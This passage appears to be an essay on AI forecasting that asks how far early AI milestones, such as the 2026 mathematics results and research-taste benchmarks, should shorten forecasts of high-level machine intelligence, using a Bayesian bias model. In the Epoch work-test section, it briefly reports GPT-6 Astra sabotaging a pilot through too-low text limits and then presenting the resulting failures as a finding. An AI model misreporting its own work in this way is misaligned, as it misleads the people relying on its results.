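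The idea of a shared mistake has the least support. Forecasters on Metaculus guessed too low on benchmarks and too high on several other measures, and studies found almost no connection between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range views. But comparing forecasters with one another wouldn't reveal a mistake that nearly all of them made, such as overlooking how much language models would improve with more computing power. Detecting that kind of error requires checking forecasts against broad outcomes, such as AI taking over a whole occupation. The best-known predictions of that sort, about radiologists and drivers, set the date too early, although people remember them partly because they failed.

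### From AlphaGo to general-purpose models

AlphaGo relied on learning far more than Deep Blue did. Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo beat every earlier Go program even with its tree search switched off. Much of its strength therefore came from its neural networks, which are the part most likely to be useful elsewhere. But the search used some hand-designed features specific to Go, and Silver and Huang drew on their own knowledge of the game when they designed the networks and the training. Brundage would have found the result more significant if DeepMind had simply applied its existing Atari program to Go.

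He also pointed out the lack of transfer, the ability to use what a system has learned on one task to do another. DeepMind could retrain the method for chess, but the program that beat Lee Sedol could only play Go.

The leading models of 2026 are different, because a single model does many unrelated things. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes several examples from November. Claude Fable 5.2 spent eight days coordinating more than 1,000 copies of itself and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, tried to predict the structures of 34 protein shells of a kind used to deliver gene therapy, and predicted 28 accurately. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for the previous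 version.

The robot result is the best evidence of transfer. Anthropic, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the model improved even on robot tasks it had never been explicitly trained for. A company could also build a broad model by training it separately for each field, but its successes would then be a collection of narrow ones.

Scores on different tests also tend to rise together. Epoch AI found that results in maths and general computer use correlated with results in programming and security, perhaps because they all draw on one underlying ability. This is weaker evidence, because newer models usually get more training of every kind, which alone would make the scores rise together. Progress is also uneven across subjects. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored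 170 for maths on Epoch AI's capability index but only 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether a narrow milestone carries over to harder work. In July 2025, several AI models each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the results shocked mathematicians but did not necessarily mean AI would make important progress in research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. Brundage had raised much the same doubt about Go.

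In this case the ability did carry over within fifteen months. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, apparently by the same model, covering 372 problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. One ranking put 90 of the solved problems among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

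Even people who expected this were surprised by how soon it came. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, published in late 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would sweep through the literature "in the next few years" and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them famous. OpenAI's sweep came within about a year, though it solved hundreds of problems and not yet thousands.

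The overall success rate was about 9%, and OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. Without this, nobody can tell what kinds of mathematics are still hard for it. Counting the problems AI has solved on a list drawn up for another purpose is more informative, and METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests using several such lists, including the Millennium problems. Six of the seven Millennium problems were still open at the start of 2026, and by late November AI had solved two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

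These results are strong evidence that one method works across mathematics, from algebra to probability. They have done less to speed up AI research. One of the October papers gives a theoretically faster way of multiplying large matrices, which accounts for most of the computing in neural networks, but nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

They also fit the areas where early milestones have clustered: mathematics, programming and tests of language. Mathematical work is exceptionally easy to check, because a program can verify a whole proof line by line. But solving stated problems is only part of mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's highest honour, signed a letter warning that AI companies could close down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

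### AI that designs AI experiments

An early milestone in AI research bears more directly on HLMI than one in Go or geometry, because researchers can use the new ability to build the next system. OpenAI thinks its models are approaching that point. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

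*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this ability, "experimental research taste", which means choosing good experiments for a given problem and drawing the right conclusions from them. Its eight tasks are typical of work at AI companies, such as improving a language model's training data. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words, and the same separate AI model always writes and runs the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt is the standard.

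They scored the models by how much computing time they saved. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a result and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. Among the best models at each date, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

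That acceleration disappears when the computing time is ignored. The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear change of pace over the whole period. So AI has recently become much quicker at reaching a good result, but its best results have improved at the same rate as before. The trend in speed is more useful for forecasting how much research a lab can do with its existing computers, and the trend in final quality is more useful for forecasting results beyond what people could have reached.

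Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the final submissions for new ideas by comparing them with the published literature. It found none with a truly new component, and there were none in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so these results don't show that AI can only recombine what people have already thought of. Forty hours on a single processor may be too little for anyone to invent something useful.

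The tasks leave out the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the estimated 77% agreement among people. The researchers might be wrong about which project would succeed, so agreeing with them isn't the same as being right.

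### Robots, freelance projects and office work

AI has made progress outside mathematics and programming, but fewer milestones there have arrived early. In robotics, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. But a factory line is much more predictable than a private home, and one failure in 25 would be too many for most jobs.

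In October 2025, AI still could not complete most long projects for paying customers. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, describes a test in which AI agents attempted freelance projects in fields such as product design and data analysis, and a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. That figure predates all the 2026 models, so it is a useful baseline for measuring progress but weak evidence of what AI can do now.

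Epoch AI has run a more recent test on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Its reviewers grade each model's output by the standard they apply to employees. In the October 2026 round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

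An AI that scores 65% may have met only the easy requirements, so the score doesn't mean it can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. An early milestone can therefore be genuine and still save little work if a person has to find and fix the mistakes.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which tested six newer models. None reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

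This test slightly understates AI's progress because Epoch AI's staff removed a chart-making task before the October round, on the grounds that Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If a test dropped every task once AI could do it, AI would always appear unable to do any of them. But one basic chart is a small exception, and it doesn't change the conclusion that models that can settle famous open problems still fall short at ordinary research work.

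### Tasks with checkable answers

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, milestones reached earlier than predicted in mathematics and programming are weak evidence about when HLMI will arrive, because HLMI must also perform open-ended tasks.

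Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's versions as if they were conference submissions. They scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

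The agent did all the engineering without help. It also proposed research directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but quickly dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of its model credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, it added caveats to its findings instead of improving the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same faults.

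Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A reader of AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objected that managing a budget and deciding when to stop depend partly on the software around a model. The repeat with different software partly addresses that objection. The experiment is good evidence of a gap in the summer of 2026, but showing that the gap is growing would require running the same test at two different times.

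Jaffe and Sherburn have some evidence on this from four of their tasks, which they made messier by hiding how they would score the results. The models had to work out their own measures of success. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The proportional drop was similar for both models, at a little over half.

If the multiplier doubles every three months, losing half of it sets a model back by only about three months. On that reading, milestones on tidy tasks would be a good early sign of what AI will soon do on messy ones. But with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The messy versions also still gave the models a definite problem and a hidden score, which makes them much closer to a benchmark than writing a good paper is. The disagreement will be easier to settle when Kirgis and colleagues repeat their experiment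 with newer models, as they plan to.

### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI contrasts his view with that of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Their timelines differ in large part because Erdil considers benchmarks a weaker guide to progress towards HLMI than Lifland does. An early milestone would therefore give Lifland much more reason than Erdil to shorten his timeline.

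RE-Bench, the set of machine learning tasks on which AI passed the human standard in 2025, shows why someone might hold Erdil's view. Its tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas researchers at an AI company may work with millions of lines of code and have many things going on at once. Hong's results also support Erdil's view. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores but 17 points apart on the work of Epoch's staff. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, likewise complains that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

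The best reply to Erdil is that customers pay for usefulness, and in 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was nearly double what even forecasters with short timelines had expected. Epoch AI offers this as a counterexample to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict.

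Revenue is good evidence that benchmark progress has reached the economy. It is weaker evidence about HLMI, because companies can earn a great deal from AI that helps programmers even if it can't do most other jobs. A large increase in one measure of AI's output doesn't have to produce an equal increase in the next. In computer security, for example, METR found that the number of known software flaws has grown much faster in 2026 than the number that attackers are known to have exploited.

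### The slowest part

HLMI arrives only when AI has the last of the required capabilities. Suppose it requires ten, and forecasters expect nine to take ten years and the tenth to take twenty. If the nine take only five years and the tenth arrives on schedule, the forecasters were much too pessimistic about nine of the ten capabilities but exactly right about HLMI. Anyone who had halved their HLMI forecast because the nine came early would have predicted HLMI ten years too soon.

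The tenth capability could be physical work in unpredictable places, learning a new skill with as little practice as a person needs, or judging which problems are worth working on. The mathematics milestones that arrived early provide little direct evidence about any of these.

In the example, however, forecasters know which capability will come last. Suppose that each of the ten has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, independently of the others. The chance that all ten arrive in time is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If nine arrive early and the tenth still has a 50% chance, the chance of HLMI within twenty years rises to 50%. Real capabilities aren't independent, so the true effect would be smaller, but an early arrival still matters if that capability might have been the last to arrive.

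In a 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals in 2066, five years after they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Someone who took those dates seriously would have considered mathematics one of the most likely obstacles to HLMI, and AI has now largely overcome it. Mastering Go removed a much less important obstacle, because few people thought that an inability to play board games was holding back HLMI.

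Researchers' poor record at predicting the order of milestones also weakens the slowest-part argument. They may be just as wrong about which capability will come last. The physical skills that look like the main obstacle today could prove easier than something nobody has listed.

### How automated research changes the calculation

The slowest-part argument also assumes that the capabilities arrive independently. If AI research is one of the nine that come early, it can speed up the tenth.

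In the example, the tenth capability needs twenty years of research at the normal pace. After five years, AI takes over much of the research and triples its speed. The remaining fifteen years of work then take five, so HLMI arrives after ten years instead of twenty. If a third of the remaining work can't be sped up, perhaps because it involves testing robots in real homes, that part still takes five years and the rest takes a little over three, so HLMI arrives after about thirteen years. Even if all the other remaining research were infinitely fast, HLMI would still take ten years.

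AI as Normal Technology makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If AI did 80% of the work in AI research a hundred times as fast, the research would take 20% + 0.8% = 20.8% of the original time, so progress would be about 4.8 times as fast. If AI sped up only half of the work by that much, progress would be about twice as fast. To help find the parts that AI can't yet speed up, Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

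Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their measurements would imply for two existing models of AI progress, including the AI Futures Project's model with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. In that model, the faster improvement in experimental taste moved the median date for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that better taste alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, which depend on the assumptions that the recent trend continues, that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at designing experiments, and that tests on one processor represent research on many thousands.

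The other calculation, which tests whether AI could sustain progress in its own algorithms without people or additional hardware, shows more clearly what the conclusion depends on. The answer depends on how much results improve when researchers are better, which economists can estimate only roughly. In a fully automated lab, progress sustained itself across most of the plausible range. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and it never did once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

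A few tasks that AI can't do could therefore prevent the acceleration that would make the slowest capability arrive sooner. The failures in open-ended research thus matter more than their small number suggests. If AI's weak judgement about which research to pursue improves as quickly as its experiments have, early milestones in AI research are a good reason to expect HLMI sooner. Otherwise, they mainly mean that human researchers will get more done.

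HLMI also requires machines to do physical work, and faster software research may not make robots cheaper or more dexterous. Alex Albert of Anthropic predicts that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too", meaning that general methods with enough computing power will beat specialised ones, as they have in other fields. Fable 5.2's jump on the simulated robot fits his prediction. But a simulated arm doesn't wear out or cost anything to replace, and to count towards HLMI, a robot that can do a cleaner's job must also do it for less than the cleaner's wage.

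## How far a record of early arrivals should move a forecast

Suppose someone's median forecast puts HLMI twenty years away, and she then learns that AI milestones have been arriving in half the predicted time. Halving her forecast to ten years would be too large a change, because some of those early arrivals were luck, and because people who misjudge how soon AI will write essays may not misjudge HLMI in the same way. A simple statistical model can allow for both.

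### A model of forecasters' bias

The error for each milestone is the natural logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted lead time. If experts expected to wait ten years for Go and waited two, the ratio is 0.2 and its logarithm is −1.61. With logarithms, half the predicted time (−0.69) and twice the predicted time (+0.69) are errors of equal size in opposite directions, so they average to zero. The raw ratios, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25, which would make the same forecaster appear to predict arrivals too early.

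The model treats each log ratio as the sum of two parts. One is a bias that all the forecasts share, because it comes from how forecasters think. The other is noise that differs from one milestone to the next, such as a large company deciding to take up a problem. Before she looks at any record, the forecaster assumes that the bias is probably close to zero, with a standard deviation of τ. The noise has a standard deviation of σ. If n independent milestones have an average log ratio of m, her best estimate of the bias is

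m × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

The fraction multiplying m is the share of the average error she should attribute to bias. It is small when she has few milestones or the noise is large, and it approaches 1 as n grows because the noise averages out.

She then multiplies the estimated bias by a transfer factor, k, which is the share of the bias in milestone forecasts that carries over to HLMI forecasts. k is 0 if the record is irrelevant and 1 if people misjudge HLMI exactly as they misjudge milestones. She raises e (about 2.718) to the power of this product, then multiplies her old median by the result to get the new one.

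For illustration, let τ be 0.4, σ be 0.8 and k be 0.5. With τ at 0.4, she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the shared bias multiplies waits by something between 0.67 and 1.5. With σ at 0.8, luck alone often makes a wait less than half or more than double what an unbiased forecaster would predict. Go then works out as follows:

1. The average log ratio, from one case, is −1.61.
2. The share to blame on bias is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.64) = 0.2.
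3. The estimated bias is 0.2 × −1.61 = −0.32.
4. Half of that carries over to HLMI, which leaves −0.16.
5. The new median is 20 × e^(−0.16), or about 17.0 years.

So a forecast five times too long for Go takes only three years off a twenty-year forecast for HLMI. The same inputs give these results for other records:

| Record | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait | Independent cases | New median (years) |
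|---|---|---|---|
| Go, ten years predicted and two taken | 0.2 | 1 | 17.0 |
| Ten unrelated milestones | 0.5 | 10 | 15.6 |
| Ten milestones worth two independent cases | 0.5 | 2 | 17.8 |
| The same, from a fair record | 0.8 | 2 | 19.3 |
| Go, using Yamashita's 2011 forecast | 1.25 | 1 | 20.5 |
| Chess, using Simon's 1957 forecast | 4 | 1 | 23.0 |

The pessimistic forecast for Go and the optimistic one for chess each move the median by three years, in opposite directions. Counting both gives a median of 19.6 years.

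Go's early arrival is better evidence of the direction of forecasters' bias than of its size. With these inputs, it raises the probability that forecasters tend to predict milestones too late from 50% to about 82%, but much of that 82% comes from biases too small to matter.

The formula assumes a randomly chosen case, so even three years is too much if Go got into the discussion because it was surprising. With noise of 0.8 and no bias, about one milestone in 45 would arrive in a fifth of the predicted time or less, and a list of thirty milestones would have a roughly even chance of including at least one that early.

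### How ten cases become two

When one advance in language models makes several milestones arrive early, the forecast errors for those milestones are correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, n milestones provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, ten milestones provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Adding more milestones of the same kind hardly helps, because at that correlation even a thousand of them would provide less evidence than 2.3 independent cases. A forecaster who has already counted the tests that ChatGPT passed would learn more from a few milestones in household robotics than from another fifty written exams.

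### Which input matters most

Nobody has measured these inputs well, so the table varies them one at a time. It starts from ten milestones that were reached in half the predicted time and together count as two independent cases, which gave 17.8 years.

| Input | Range | New median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer factor, k | 0 to 1 | 20.0 to 15.9 |
| Prior spread of the bias, τ | 0.2 to 0.8 | 19.2 to 15.9 |
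| Noise, σ | 1.6 to 0.4 | 19.2 to 15.9 |
| Independent cases, n | 1 to 10 | 18.7 to 15.6 |
| Actual wait ÷ predicted wait | 0.8 to 0.3 | 19.3 to 16.4 |

The rows for τ and σ match because only their ratio affects the estimate. Someone who starts out confident that experts are unbiased gets the same answer as someone who thinks luck plays a large part.

The transfer factor, k, has the widest effect on the forecast, and it is the one input that more milestones can't determine. Even if AI had reached thousands of independent milestones in half the predicted time, the new median could be anywhere from ten years, if k is 1, to twenty, if k is 0. To estimate k, a forecaster would need evidence that links errors in milestone forecasts to errors in forecasts of broader goals, such as whether the methods behind the milestones generalise.

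The assumed noise, a standard deviation of 0.8 in the log ratio of actual to predicted time, is easier to check. Of eight milestones from the 2016 researcher survey, AI has met six, ranging from poker to publishable theorems, in an average of 51% of the predicted time (averaging the logarithms). It probably hasn't met the other two, which are laundry and playing Go after only as much practice as a human gets. If it met both today, the average would rise to 67%, and the log ratios would have a standard deviation of 0.76, close to the assumed value. These eight aren't a fair sample of the survey's 32 milestones, so the averages mainly show how much it matters to leave out milestones that haven't been met yet.

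### A shorter median or a wider spread

So far the forecaster has moved her median and kept the same confidence in it. The record may instead mean that she was too confident in her forecast.

Suppose her forecast is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If the median is 20 years and the log spread (the standard deviation of that curve) is 0.5, she gives about a two-thirds chance that HLMI arrives between 12 and 33 years from now. If the log spread is 1.0, that range widens to between 7 and 54 years.

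| Median | Log spread | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.5 | 0.3% | 8% | 8% |
| 15.6 years | 0.5 | 1% | 19% | 3% |
| 20 years | 1.0 | 8% | 24% | 24% |
| 15.6 years | 1.0 | 13% | 33% | 17% |

Shortening the median to 15.6 years, the largest change in the first set of examples, raises the chance of HLMI within five years from 0.3% to about 1%. Doubling the spread instead, with the median unchanged, raises it to 8%. She would have to cut the median to ten years to get 8% without changing the spread. So the spread matters more than the median for plans that depend on whether HLMI could come very soon.

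A wider spread also triples the chance of waiting more than forty years, so widening a forecast is different from shortening it. A forecaster should shorten her timeline if most past outcomes came earlier than the median forecasts, and widen it if they fell on both sides of the medians but too often outside the ranges forecasters gave. The Metaculus tournament forecasts had no overall lean in either direction but included some very large misses, which supports widening.

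Cotra's forecast of METR's 50% time horizon had both faults. Her January 2026 article on the blog Planned Obsolescence gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. If that forecast was roughly lognormal, its standard deviation was about 0.6 in natural-log units, and it gave only about a 1% chance to anything over 100 hours. By early March, her best guess was over 100 hours. Doubling the standard deviation in January would have raised that 1% to about 12%.

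In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she concludes that the median and especially the 80th percentile of her forecast should have been higher. The doubling time since 2024, about four months, implied 43 hours by the end of 2026, and the pace of 2025 alone implied 54. She had taken the faster trend seriously, but the upper part of her range barely allowed for it.

How much a forecaster should widen their range depends on how wide it already is. Adamczewski's combined survey forecast is already wide, with a log spread of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, because it includes the disagreement between researchers. A single forecaster who gives a narrow range around one year should widen it more.

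Allowing for more uncertainty doesn't always raise the chance of an early arrival. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project widened his forecast of when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. He had got a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the group's model. Lifland and colleagues report that he found this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80% to allow for errors in the model, which he expected to make the date later.

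### Counting the same surprise twice

The formula is meant for a forecast made before the surprises. If the twenty-year forecast was made later, it may already include some or all of the correction.

Suppose an expert with a twenty-year median sees AlphaGo win, applies the model and publishes a new median of 17.0 years. A reader who knows that experts were wrong about Go multiplies that by the same factor, 0.85, and gets 14.5. If a journalist then does the same to the reader's figure, the result is 12.3. The reader and the journalist have shortened the forecast by almost five more years without any new evidence.

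It is easy to make this mistake with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because respondents had already seen ChatGPT when they shortened their HLMI forecast by thirteen years. But the date of a forecast doesn't show whether it accounts for a surprising event, since a person can see the event and not revise. It is better to compare the forecast with one the same person made before the event. If it moved by about as much as the model implies it should, it needs no further adjustment.

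A forecaster can avoid double counting in her own work by asking of each piece of news whether she had expected it. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, does this for the first half of the year. METR's time horizon had kept doubling about every four months, which he found impressive, but he had predicted it and so didn't revise. Five things did surprise him in the direction of earlier AGI:

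- useful AI agents arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed;
- revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected;
- Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly;
- the company's Mythos model put AI about three months ahead of the trend;
- giving models more computing time per question turned out to be cheaper than he had thought.

He weighed these against AI's continued trouble with messy practical work, such as running a café. On balance, he shortened his timeline by about one year.

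Part of that year reverses an earlier revision. In January, Wiblin had argued that much of the progress in 2025 came from letting models work longer on each question, and that this might soon make them more expensive than people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then found that on METR's tasks the cost had stayed at around 3% of a human worker's. Comparing only his January and July forecasts would therefore overstate how much the other news moved him.

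Double counting can also happen when several methods share the same data. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated when AI could replace a company's programmers by extending three trends (time horizons, how much AI speeds up coding, and revenue), and the results nearly agreed. A fourth estimate, based on the measured pace of *AI 2027*, gave a similar date, mid-2027. Lifland and colleagues report that he found the agreement interesting. But the grades for *AI 2027* also rest partly on time horizons, AI's effect on research speed, and revenue. The fourth estimate would probably have agreed with the others even if all three measures were misleading, so it deserves much less weight than an independent one.

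### Surprises that a forecaster can see coming

Someone who has been surprised by AI three years in a row may well expect to be surprised again. If she does, she should revise her forecast now.

The rule behind this is conservation of expected evidence, a name that comes from Yudkowsky. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, it follows from probability theory, where it also goes by the name of the law of total expectation. If H is a hypothesis and E is something she might observe, then

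P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E).

A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose she gives HLMI within twenty years a 50% chance, and thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing some test next year. If a pass would raise her probability to 55%, a failure must lower it to 30%, since 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%. If she would instead stay at 50% after a failure, her expected probability for next year is 54%, so her probability today ought to be 54% too.

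In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to people who grow more worried with each new AI model. He writes about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but the reasoning also works for dates. He points out that people can often predict the direction in which they will revise, contrary to a common misreading of the rule. A voter who is 99% sure her candidate has won can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her surer. A 1% chance of falling from 99% to zero balances the likely small rise.

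The mistake he has in mind comes from not picturing a future model clearly. Someone might think GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if she saw such a model, and at 10% if GPT-6 turned out to be less capable. Her probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But if she goes by how she feels now, while GPT-6 is still abstract to her, she may say 10%.

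Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the relevant kind of AI existing by then at 65%. Together these imply that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such AI existed. When he imagined facing machines that could outdo people in science and strategy, he realised he would be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

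A forecaster can check her timelines by asking what probability she would give HLMI if the next few milestones arrived as she expects. Suppose she now gives HLMI by 2035 a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's models will be good enough to move her to 40%, and otherwise she would stay at 20%. Her probability should already be 34%, the average of 40% and 20% weighted by their 70% and 30% chances.

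The rule also limits how often large revisions should happen. The chance that a probability ever becomes x times as large should be at most one in x. Someone who gives HLMI by 2035 a 5% chance must think she is at most 25% likely to ever raise that to 20%. If she can easily imagine saying 20% after one year of strong AI progress, 5% is too low.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, and medians behave differently. In the lognormal forecast with a median of twenty years and a log spread of 1.0, if five years pass without HLMI or other relevant news, the median moves from year 20 to just past year 22, because HLMI can no longer arrive in those first five years. The forecaster can be 92% sure in advance that this will happen, since she gives HLMI an 8% chance of arriving within the five years, but she has no reason to move her median now. Someone whose predicted date hasn't moved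 for five years has therefore, in effect, become slightly more optimistic about AI's speed.

One reason not to apply the rule too literally is that a predicted change of mind justifies revising now only if the forecaster trusts her future judgement. Someone with a fear of flying knows that she will feel more certain of a crash once on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today. A forecaster should revise early only when she expects new evidence, rather than a change in mood, to change her mind. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more. But Wiblin describes opinion about AI as having swung wildly since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology, which gives some cause for doubt. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and compared them to a powerful alien tool two months later.

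The other reason is that the old forecast may have been bad. The updating model treats twenty years as a considered starting point and pulls every revision back towards it. If she picked twenty years in a few seconds, she gains little by staying consistent with it. Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and moving to whatever now looks right, even if the jump makes the earlier figure look foolish.

### Cotra's caution

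Along with ten task predictions for 2026, Cotra gave odds that some much larger events would happen by the end of the year. She gave 10% to nearly full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave 5% to an AI that outperforms the top human expert in every field, and 2.5% to AI systems that could maintain themselves and grow if all humans died. In August, after finding that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she shouldn't necessarily raise such odds "mechanically".

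She gives two reasons. First, she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI. In the model's terms, that makes the average ratio too low and the transfer factor smaller. Second, several people whose views she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish. If they were right, an early milestone may only justify the odds she already held. Something like this had happened by March, when she wrote that 10% for automated research felt about right again after others had called it a bit high.

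Cotra has a further reason, which is conservation of expected evidence. Seeing an event that had a probability of p can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 1/p. Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest Olympiad problem, so its success could raise a 10% forecast to at most 12.5%. Success at a harder task, such as producing a publishable maths paper, which she put at 20%, could raise it to 50%. But it would do so only if AI could never manage that task without also being about to automate AI research, and nobody thinks that is true of a publishable maths paper.

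Her record for 2025 also shows the risk of automatically correcting for past errors. She overestimated the scores on nearly every benchmark in AI Digest's survey, with FrontierMath as the exception, but underestimated revenue, forecasting $17 billion when the result was about $30 billion. If she had responded by lowering her benchmark forecasts for 2026, her time-horizon forecast would have been even further off.

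A forecaster this cautious can nearly always find a reason why the latest milestone was a special case, and so never revise. The AI Futures Project uses a procedure that leaves less room for this. The group writes down a detailed path for the future, waits a while, then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, it measures how fast, and stretches or shrinks the rest of the path to match. The group has used this procedure even when it led to a later date. In February 2026, its finding that events were moving at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* pushed the scenario's superintelligence back to mid-2029.

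This is the strongest answer to Cotra, and it works best when the milestones lead directly to the outcome being forecast. Progress in coding is relevant to when AI will replace programmers, so a transfer factor near 1 is reasonable there. For HLMI, full scaling changes the forecast much more than the record can justify. If progress ran at 1.4 times the expected pace, the middle of Cotra's range, full scaling would cut a twenty-year wait to 14.3 years. The updating model, with two independent cases and a transfer factor of 0.5, would cut it to 18.9. At 65% of the expected pace, full scaling would lengthen the wait to 31 years, and the model would lengthen it to 21.5.

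Scaling also assumes that progress will continue at its pace so far. In February, the AI Futures Project instead expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Accounting for that slowdown moved its date for superintelligence again, to mid-2030.

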